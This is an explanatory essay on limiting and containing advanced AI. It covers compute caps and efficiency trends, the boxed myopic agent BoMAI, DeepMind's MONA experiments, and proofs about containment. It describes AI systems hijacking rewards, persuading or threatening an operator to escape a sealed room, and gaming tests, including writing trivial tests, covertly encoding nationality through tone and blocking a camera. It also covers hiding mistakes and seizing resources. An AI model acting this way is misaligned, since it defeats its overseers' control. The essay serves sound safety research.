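In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the word "stunting" for deliberately weakening a system, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or keeping information from it. He argues that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dull software, while one stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to become more intelligent.

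Whether any budget is both useful and safe depends on the task. Suppose S1 becomes useful at 10 units of computing power and dangerous at 40. Its engineers can give it 20 and have some margin on both sides. If it instead becomes dangerous at 8, no budget is both useful and safe. Omohundro's plan assumes the first case, but some of S1's work makes this doubtful. To help design a worldwide defence against malicious AI, S1 would have to be good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, a skill it would also need to break into them.

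In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggested limiting an AI to roughly human ability. They would restrict its computing power and memory, and add deliberate weaknesses at particular tasks, so that it did no better than a person.

Human ability is a sensible target but hard to turn into a hardware limit. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, and a program doesn't have to work the way a brain does. An ordinary phone can beat any person at chess, so a machine slow enough to be at human level on one task may far exceed it on another. Slowing a system down gives people more time to check its work, but the system can still reach the same conclusions later.

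### Why a fixed cap weakens

Omohundro's ladder describes the best possible program for each budget. Real programs fall well short of that, and researchers can close some of the gap without any new hardware. Effective compute is a measure that takes this into account:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. If efficiency doubles every d months, a cap that stays fixed for T months ends up allowing

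2^(T/d)

times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an AI under a fixed cap on computing power could do 64 times as much after four years.

A newer estimate of the rate of progress is lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the best publicly known training methods and the best public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44 times, or a doubling roughly every 13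 months.

The fastest rate comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a note by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that training time fell 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026. The table shows how each rate would affect what an AI could do under a fixed cap on computing power.

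| Source of the estimate | Efficiency doubles every | Increase after one year | Increase after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 13 months | 1.9 times | 12 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| The small-model contest | 4.4 months | 6.5 times | 1,800 times |

The last row is unlikely to hold for large models, because contestants could tune their methods to a single task and the model has only 124 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). But Patel and Han's experiments were also tiny by the standards of leading companies. They suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones. They also note that many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their measure does not count.

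S1's engineers gave it 20 units of computing power because it became dangerous at 40. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency improvement, 20 units could do what used to take 40 after 13 months, provided that S1 ran the improved methods. Omohundro's plan lets a system improve itself in specified ways, so the engineers would have to consider efficiency when deciding which ways to allow.

One developer's methods can be several years of progress ahead of another's. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding company Magic describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less computation, at a training cost of about half a million dollars. The comparison measures how well the two models predict text, before the later training that turns such a model into an assistant or agent. The result suggests that a regulator who based a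 computing cap on DeepSeek's methods would badly underestimate what Magic could build under it.

### What OpenAI's loss data can tell us

In November 2026, OpenAI released some of the most detailed evidence on the pace of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports measurements of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. Pachocki proposed that AI developers use this loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

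Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines joined at the date where the slope changed most clearly. The data cover 13 models released since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and about 17% a year after that.

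The exact ratio is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR finds a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the code sample was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

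The break may also have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had spare computing power to train larger models. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up and might flatten again.

The main difficulty in choosing a cap is that loss falls both when developers use more computation and when they use it better, and the curve on its own doesn't separate the two effects. A cap would have prevented the improvement that came from larger training runs, but not the improvement that came from better methods. The data therefore can't be used to calculate a new value for d, although they are a reason not to assume that the old rate will continue.

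### Training a model and running it

Training a model takes computing power, and so does each later use of it. Omohundro's budgets apply to a system while it runs. Most proposals for governments focus on training, because a large training run is easier to notice: it needs thousands of chips working together for weeks.

A cap on training has to cover every stage. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and this improvement does not show up in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which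 OpenAI released almost three years apart, so a rule that covered only pretraining would have missed most of what changed in between.

A cap on training also doesn't limit how many copies of the finished model people run, or how long each copy works on a problem. Many recent models do better when they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that the capability indexes show no break because models differ in how well they use this extra text. The indexes don't limit this text, so a model's score can improve without much change in its pretraining loss.

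Limiting the resources an AI can use while running might hold back gains in its abilities. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that these limits may be the reason, but also notes that developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of test. If they did, models might learn to do more with five attempts.

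Caps on the computing power used to train and to run a model work best together. If only running were capped, a developer could train a model so capable that even a small running budget was dangerous. A cap on training alone would let a developer make up for a weaker model by running many copies.

### Caps for a whole society

Some people want governments to limit computing power for every AI developer. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model, to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one, to keep it from working too fast for people to control. He would forbid anything larger until countries agreed to raise the limits.

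Aguirre doesn't think it would be enough to solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want. Companies or governments could still use such systems to concentrate power, and a country that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might go to war. He thinks caps on computation are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers would have to measure and report the computation they used, and security features in the chips could enforce some of the limits.

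Under Aguirre's running cap, a model that needs a trillion operations to write each word could write up to 100 million words a second. That is enough for a very large number of copies to work at once, so this cap would mainly restrain the largest projects.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, a thousandth of Aguirre's, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above that limit and monitor those above 10²². Members would keep track of AI chips and register any group of more than 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's widely used H100. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, a developer could do as much with 10²⁴ operations in about 11 years as with 10²⁷ today.

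The registration rule is strict because a small group of chips can do a lot if it runs for long enough. An H100 can carry out perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would take about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. A secret cluster of 1,600 would take less than three weeks.

Magic's results show how much efficiency matters even under a limit this low. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro using about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, around half the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The treaty would therefore have forbidden DeepSeek's pretraining run, which used roughly 50 times as much, while allowing Magic to make an equally good base model under monitoring. Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem and would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. That ban would be much harder to enforce, because a few people can test an idea on a small computer and keep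 the result secret.

Governments are a long way from adopting either plan. The White House and six AI companies reached an agreement in September 2026, but it is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Caps would also deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. A cap limits the number of operations in a training run whatever the run's purpose, so it could stop a large medical model as well as a dangerous general one. Aguirre replies that developers could still build powerful tools for medicine and science if they avoided combining great intelligence, broad abilities and independence in one system. But a tool that stayed below the cap might still be worse than the system it replaced, and patients waiting for a treatment would bear some of that loss. Losing these benefits would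 also give each country a reason to raise its own cap if it suspected a rival of cheating.

### Tightening a cap and buying time

Regulators can lower a cap as efficiency improves. To keep effective compute constant, they would have to halve the cap each time efficiency doubles. At Patel and Han's rate, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 8 × 10²⁵ after four years. If regulators assumed that efficiency doubled every 13 months but it really doubled every eight, developers would by then have about five times as much effective compute as intended. Lowering the cap would also forbid training runs that had been legal the year before, and companies that had already paid for the chips would object.

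A limit on loss would adjust automatically to more efficient methods, because a developer who could lower a model's loss with less computation would reach the limit sooner. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how this would work under Pachocki's proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

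Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica notes in discussing Kaplan's article. They could also look for better training methods while they waited, so that their models improved suddenly once they could exceed the limit. Comparing companies would be difficult too, since loss depends on the test text and on how each model divides it up.

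Even a cap that nobody tightens would slow progress. Suppose developers would otherwise use four times as much computation each year, while efficiency grows 1.9-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, would then grow 7.6-fold in a year. With physical compute frozen, efficiency alone would take a little over three years to produce the same increase. If efficiency instead doubled every eight months, effective compute would grow about 11.3-fold in a year without the cap, and efficiency alone would take about two years and four months to match that.

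The delay could be longer, because efficiency may depend on growing budgets. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that some methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Developers who could not do the larger run would miss most of that gain. Davidson therefore thinks methods might improve much more slowly if training runs could not grow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026).

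AI could shorten the delay again by doing more of the research. Davidson notes that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, and that METR found no such obstacle ahead. Patel and Han report a similar concern from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in training text are the kind automated researchers could find by trying different collections and seeing which worked best. If AI systems found improvements twice as fast, so that efficiency doubled every six and a half months, the same cap would delay a year's progress by only about a year.

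## An AI designed to gain nothing from leaving its box

The argument that a capable system would persuade people to lift its limits assumes that the system would do better without those limits. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that would not, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). A myopic agent values only what happens within a short, fixed period. BoMAI exists only as mathematics, because no computer could run it.

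The chess robot had reason to ask its owner for another 100 hours because the games it might win later outweighed the one it gave up to ask. If it counted only the games it won in its first 100 hours, it would give up a game by asking and gain nothing, whatever the owner answered, so it wouldn't ask.

BoMAI's designers intend it to earn reward by doing good work, but because it learns by reinforcement learning, it aims at the reward itself. A capable enough agent might earn the most by seizing control of whatever delivers its reward and getting rid of anyone who could interfere. Cohen and colleagues call this "reward hijacking" and consider it the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser rather than a malfunction. They designed the box so that hijacking would come too late to benefit the agent.

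### The sealed room

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door. An episode goes as follows:

1. A human operator starts the episode, and the door locks. The episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit.
2. At each step the agent prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The agent chooses its texts to maximise its total reward for this episode only.
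4. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door unlocks. The agent gets a reward of zero for every step that was left.
5. The operator leaves, and nothing more happens until an operator starts another episode.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent can expect a reward of 0.6 at each. Suppose also that if it got out, it could give itself the maximum reward at every step of the next 100 episodes.

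| Plan | Reward in this episode | Reward in the next 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions for all ten steps | 6 | 600 |
| Persuade the operator to open the door after step four | 2.4 | 1,000 |

An agent that cared about all its future reward would try to get out, because 1,002.4 is more than 606. BoMAI compares 6 with 2.4, so it keeps answering questions. A more attractive outside world would change only the last column, which BoMAI ignores.

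BoMAI would neither gain nor lose anything by opening the door after the final step. It is therefore indifferent to the outside world, with no reason to seek power there or to avoid causing harm. This falls short of what Omohundro would prefer, which is an AI that wants to obey.

The design fails if information can leave the room during an episode, because the agent could then persuade the operator to contact someone outside, who might interfere with the rewards before the episode ended. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues propose seating the operator in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. He types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the structure, including the operator. They estimate that his risk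 is well below a coal miner's, and think a nation or a large company could afford the room.

The operator is there to judge the AI's results, not to guard it. Some tasks, such as proposing a research programme, need a person to do this, but a program could replace him for simpler ones.

### How the agent learns

It isn't enough that escape would earn the agent nothing. The agent also has to believe this, and it starts out knowing nothing about the room or the door. It begins with an enormous collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards. Each has a starting weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

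new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what happened

If two models start with equal weights, and one assigns a probability of 0.8 to the operator's latest reply while the other assigns it 0.2, the first then has four times the weight of the second. At the start of each episode, the agent takes the model with the most weight and finds the plan that would earn the most reward in that episode if that model were true.

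A learner also has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, and trying them at random could be dangerous. BoMAI instead hands some whole episodes to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses the agent's actions. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

p = min(1, η × IG)

Here IG is the information the agent expects to gain from the mentor's episode, about both the world and the mentor, and η is a constant the designers choose. As the agent learns, it expects to gain less and calls on the mentor less often.

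The agent's experience may not show which model of its reward is correct. One model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every reward correctly. But an agent that believed the second model would have a reason to influence the outside world, because it could try to trick the operator into starting something after he left that would alter the stored number.

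Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring models that need little memory during an episode. Each model has a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, for its calculations within an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Since the room is sealed, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and catch up on events there afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events as the episode runs, which should take more cells. The starting weight falls with the number of cells:

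weight ∝ β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1

Suppose the model with the typed reward needs 100 cells and the model with the stored reward needs 110. If β is 0.5, the first model's initial weight is 1,024 times the second's. If β is 0.1, it is ten billion times the second's. Experience doesn't change that ratio as long as the two models make the same predictions.

A program can also store information in its internal states, without using memory cells. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore counts each doubling of the number of states as one extra cell.

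### What the theorems guarantee

The performance results require the agent's collection to include a true model of the world and a true description of how the mentor chooses. If the world is computable, designers can ensure this in theory by including every computable possibility. The starting weights must also have finite entropy, which means the agent has only a finite amount to learn.

Under these conditions Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's role fades. If pᵢ is the probability that the mentor takes over episode i, then the expected value of

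p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

is finite. If the mentor kept taking over one episode in ten, each episode would add 0.01 and the sum would grow without end. They also prove that the agent's predictions become accurate, both for what happens when the mentor acts and for what happens when it follows its own plans. It follows that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

lim inf (Vᵢ(agent) − Vᵢ(mentor)) ≥ 0, with probability 1

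Vᵢ is the expected reward in episode i. The agent may fall short of the mentor at first, but any shortfall shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues also conjecture, though the theorem does not establish it, that the agent will become far better than any human, because people learn only a fraction of what they could from what they observe.

The safety theorem concerns "benign" models. A model is benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in influencing the outside world. The theorem is

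lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every model the agent plans with is benign) = 1

Designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by penalising memory severely enough. The proof is that the agent eventually plans only with accurate models, and a severe penalty makes it very likely that these eventually need no more memory than the true one. If every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one, only benign models are left.

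| Assumption | How well it stands up |
|---|---|
| The collection includes the true world and the true mentor | Plausible if the world is computable, but it makes the agent impossible to run |
| The starting weights have finite entropy | Designers can choose weights that meet this condition |
| Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model | Intuitive, with very little evidence |
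| No information leaves the room during an episode | An engineering problem, which nobody can test against every possible leak |
| Nobody has tampered with the computer | Necessary for almost any proof about software |

The assumption about memory is the hardest to defend. To support it, Cohen and colleagues examined ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that performed better than the median and used the width of its largest layer as a rough measure of memory. Two tasks with two or three variables needed 20 and 8 units, while two with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. They offer this mainly to show that the assumption can be tested.

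The data fall short of what the theorem needs. Two tasks with the same number of variables differed fourfold, and programmers often choose a layer's width for convenience. The theorem also needs the assumption to hold for every possible model, but the data cover only ten networks that people happened to build. A model that isn't benign might save memory by describing the operator slightly less accurately, then use that memory to describe the outside world. Cohen and colleagues assume that this becomes impossible once the required accuracy is high enough, but they don't prove it.

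A severe memory penalty may also make the agent slower to learn. The proof about the mentor puts a ceiling on the sum of the squared probabilities:

η × entropy ÷ (starting weight of the true mentor × starting weight of the true world)

If the true world-model needs 100 cells, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 makes its starting weight about 10⁷⁰ times smaller and raises the ceiling by roughly the same factor. The agent might learn far sooner than that, but the proof no longer gives a useful limit on how long people would have to wait.

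### What the agent could still do

The safety theorem does not specify the episode after which the agent's models are benign, and the operator could not tell when that episode had arrived. Before then, the agent might believe that influencing the outside world would bring it more reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that it will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that some readers will consider it "hand-waving".

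Even a fully trained BoMAI would aim to convince the operator, because he awards the points. It would give correct answers only to the extent that he could recognise them. Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception dangerous here, since people who discover a faulty answer can ask the agent for the best argument against the next one and gradually become better judges. That works if people find the fault before it does serious damage. If the answer is a design for S2, the next system in Omohundro's plan, people may not find the fault until they have switched S2 on. BoMAI would have no incentive to hide a flaw in S2 for its own later benefit, but also none to remove a flaw that the operator couldn't see.

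The 2021 paper suggests two variants that might give more accurate answers. In one, two agents share the room and argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The operator's verdict decides which one gets the reward, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent discusses a possible future event with the operator, who then states how likely he thinks it is. If he gives it a probability c, the agent's score is

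log(c) if the event happens, and log(1 − c) if it doesn't

If the operator gives an event a 90% chance, the agent scores about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't, so the agent does best by helping him predict accurately. Cohen and colleagues note that outside a box, this agent would have a reason to seize power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

The operator can still be manipulated. Although BoMAI has no reason to persuade him to release it, it does have reason to persuade him to type a high number as its reward, and flattery might work as well as a good answer. Cohen and colleagues consider a worse case, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless he gives it a high reward. They think the threat would be hard to make credible, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing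 after he left. This is a good reply if he recognises the threat and stays calm, but it is weaker if the agent can get him to do something harmful without realising it, a possibility they also mention.

Finally, nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". They compare it to minimax, a simple rule for playing games perfectly. Minimax takes far too much computation for chess or Go, but it helped researchers develop programs that play both extremely well. Cohen and colleagues hope that engineers who find a practical way to build general intelligence can use the features that make BoMAI unambitious.

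### A test on language models

Google DeepMind has tried a similar idea on systems it can train. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take a single action, such as flattering a user. Others take several, with an early action preparing for a later one, and these can be much harder to detect because each action may look harmless.

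Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow. It trains the system to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see the result. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see why they are a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this method removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but not the incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action. BoMAI has the same weakness with its operator.

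They tested this in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests, which its code could pass without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a set of thorough tests not used in training.

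The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to pass the information on through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

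The monitor may not have driven the first model to use a code. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality, and it still used the code. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before they trained it.

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the camera was supposed to end the episode when it detected this. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed one box in and stopped. Among agents with intermediate planning horizons, those that planned further ahead were more likely to block the camera.

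These tests are small. The language models took only two steps per episode, and the researchers had to tell the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. In a fourth setting, where two agents bid against each other at auctions, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. It didn't, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

MONA works only if the approval does not depend on results. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions made by a fixed copy of the model. The model in training soon learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. At the extreme, an overseer who waited for every action's final result and rewarded that would recreate ordinary training.

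This limits what a system can learn, because results are often the best evidence that a surprising idea works. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that leading players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. In theory, MONA can match the best possible strategy if the overseer's judgement is perfect, and can improve on an expert if the approval reflects how well the expert would do from each position. Farquhar and colleagues still expect it to reduce performance in practice, and in 2025 they advised developers to rely on closer monitoring for the systems of that time.

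MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one action. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A developer therefore has to keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm, which may mean very small steps for a highly capable system.

Removing an incentive from training also does not ensure that the system will lack the corresponding goal. BoMAI maximises its reward for one episode because its designers define it that way. But a language model might acquire longer-term aims from other parts of its training, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could then pursue hacks that MONA never encouraged.

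### Steep discounting and easily satisfied goals

A simpler way to make an agent short-sighted is to have it discount the future. If the discount factor is 0.9 per hour, a win one hour from now counts as 0.9 of a win now, and a win in two hours counts as 0.81. At the start of its 100 hours, the chess robot would value the wins from another 100 hours at about 0.00016 of a win. Asking for the extra hours would mean giving up a game worth 0.6 of a win, so it wouldn't ask.

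In its last hour, though, the extra time is close, so the same 100 hours are worth about 5.4 wins, and the robot should ask for them if the chance of a yes is above 11%. A robot that counts only its first 100 hours would still value the extra hours at zero. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, while a fixed horizon, like those in BoMAI and MONA, gives no weight to rewards beyond it.

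An agent can also achieve the effect of a long plan through short steps that each benefit it right away. Suppose that every hour the robot can rent a slightly faster computer, and the extra wins within that hour outweigh the rent. After 100 hours it might control a lot of computing power without having planned to. MONA is open to a version of this problem, since a system could carry out a long hack by chance if every step happened to earn approval. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a system searching for such hacks, because few strategies that look good at every step happen to be harmful overall.

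Short-sightedness makes some behaviour worse. An agent that barely values tomorrow has little reason to fear being switched off tomorrow, so the threat of punishment is much less effective. It might also use up resources or cause pollution, since the harm comes later. Under some forms of discounting, an agent's preferences between two future dates change as the dates approach. Such an agent can foresee that it will abandon its present plan, and may try to stop itself. A constant discount factor, like the robot's 0.9, avoids this.

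Designers could give an agent a goal that is easy to satisfy instead of shortening its horizon. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggests this for cases where nobody can make an AI robustly safe. Whether such a system attacks people or cooperates with them depends on the outcome it expects from each, so people can make cooperation more attractive by building systems whose demands they can meet with few resources.

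Suppose the chess robot wants to win at least 50 of its 100 games and gains nothing from further wins. With a 60% chance of winning each game, it has about a 98% chance of reaching 50. With the computers in a nearby laboratory, it could expect 72 wins and would be almost certain to reach 50. But if taking them over carried a 3% chance that someone would catch the robot and switch it off before it played, its chance of reaching 50 would fall to 97%, so it would leave them alone. A robot that wanted as many wins as possible would accept the same risk, because its expected wins would still rise from 60 to almost 70.

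The easily satisfied robot still has a small reason to want more computing power, because its success is not quite certain. It would take the computers if the risk of being caught were only 1%. More resources can nearly always make an outcome slightly more certain, so a modest goal weakens the drive to acquire them but doesn't remove it. People would still need to keep the system's risk of being caught higher than whatever it could gain.

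An agent that depends on people to keep it satisfied also has to trust them. Designers might give it almost the maximum reward just for staying in operation, and threaten to withdraw the reward if they suspected misbehaviour. The agent would have a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason to hide anything that might make them suspicious, including honest mistakes. It would also gain very little by doing its work well, since it would already have nearly everything it wanted.

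## Proofs and hardware that enforce the limits

Cohen and colleagues' guarantees for BoMAI hold only if nobody has tampered with its computer. Omohundro's proofs likewise depend on the machine behaving as the engineers' model predicts. Some computer scientists argue that it is mathematically impossible to contain a superintelligent program in this way.

### Why no test can catch every harmful program

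*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical test that correctly determines, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. A controller could use this test to block the harmful cases and let everything else run.

They show that this test would also solve the halting problem, which is to work out whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that asks it about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. The argument about harm has four steps:

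1. Take any program T and any input.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful part only if T stops.
4. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since nothing can do that for every T, no perfect test exists.

Suppose T searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Whether the new program is dangerous then depends on whether such a number exists, a question that dates from 1742. A perfect test for harm would have to answer that question and every other question that someone could put in this form.

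Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single procedure can contain it. Their strict definition of containment requires stopping the machine whenever it would do harm and letting it act whenever it would not. A controller that blocked every program it couldn't prove safe would not meet this definition, because it would also block many harmless programs. But it would still protect people, and the theorem does not rule it out. Omohundro's engineers would use this kind of controller.

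Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made the related point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to reason only about the particular programs they build, as in Yudkowsky's example of the bridge. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That is harder to imagine now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs. But Omohundro's plan covers such programs, because anything an agent starts must have the same limits.

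Alfonseca and colleagues also make a practical objection that is stronger than their theorem. They say formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligent machine that helped with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could prove such a machine harmless, but a weaker reason to doubt a limit on running time, which can hold regardless of the machine's input.

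### Every real computer is finite

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable relies on the Turing machine's endless tape. A computer with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If it receives no outside input and uses no randomness, its present state determines what it does next. After 2ᵇ steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat the same cycle forever. Running it for 2ᵇ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops. Outside input adds more cases to check, but their number is still finite.

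This is hopeless in practice. With 300 bits of memory, which is less than 40 bytes, the number of states is

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

A computer that checked a billion billion states every second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to get through them.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro use this finiteness to argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers are finite, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find or write down. Peter McCluskey makes a similar criticism in his 2023 review on the blog *Bayesian Investor*. The claim seems reasonable to him only if the search has unlimited computing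 power and people ask for exactly the properties they need. If they ask for more safety than they need, a missing proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

### Why a limit is easier to prove than harmlessness

Engineers can often avoid checking states one by one. Suppose they want to prove that a program stops after at most T steps. They add a counter, c, that starts at T. The machine subtracts one from c at every step and stops when c reaches zero. If s is the number of steps so far, then

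s + c = T

This is true at the start, when s is zero and c is T. Each step adds one to s and takes one from c, so it remains true. Since c never falls below zero, s never exceeds T.

The proof takes a few lines whether T is ten or ten trillion, and it works for any program, including one that nobody understands. Engineers only have to make sure the program cannot change the counter or run anywhere else. The counter also removes the halting problem, because every program on this machine stops.

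The counter does not prevent the program from doing harm before it stops. The Ethereum blockchain, a shared record of transactions on which anyone can run programs, similarly charges a fee called gas for each step of a program and stops the program when the gas runs out. Continuations' *On-Chain versus Off-Chain Computation, Turing Completeness and Zero Knowledge Proofs* explains that this limit does not show whether a new program will make existing ones misbehave.

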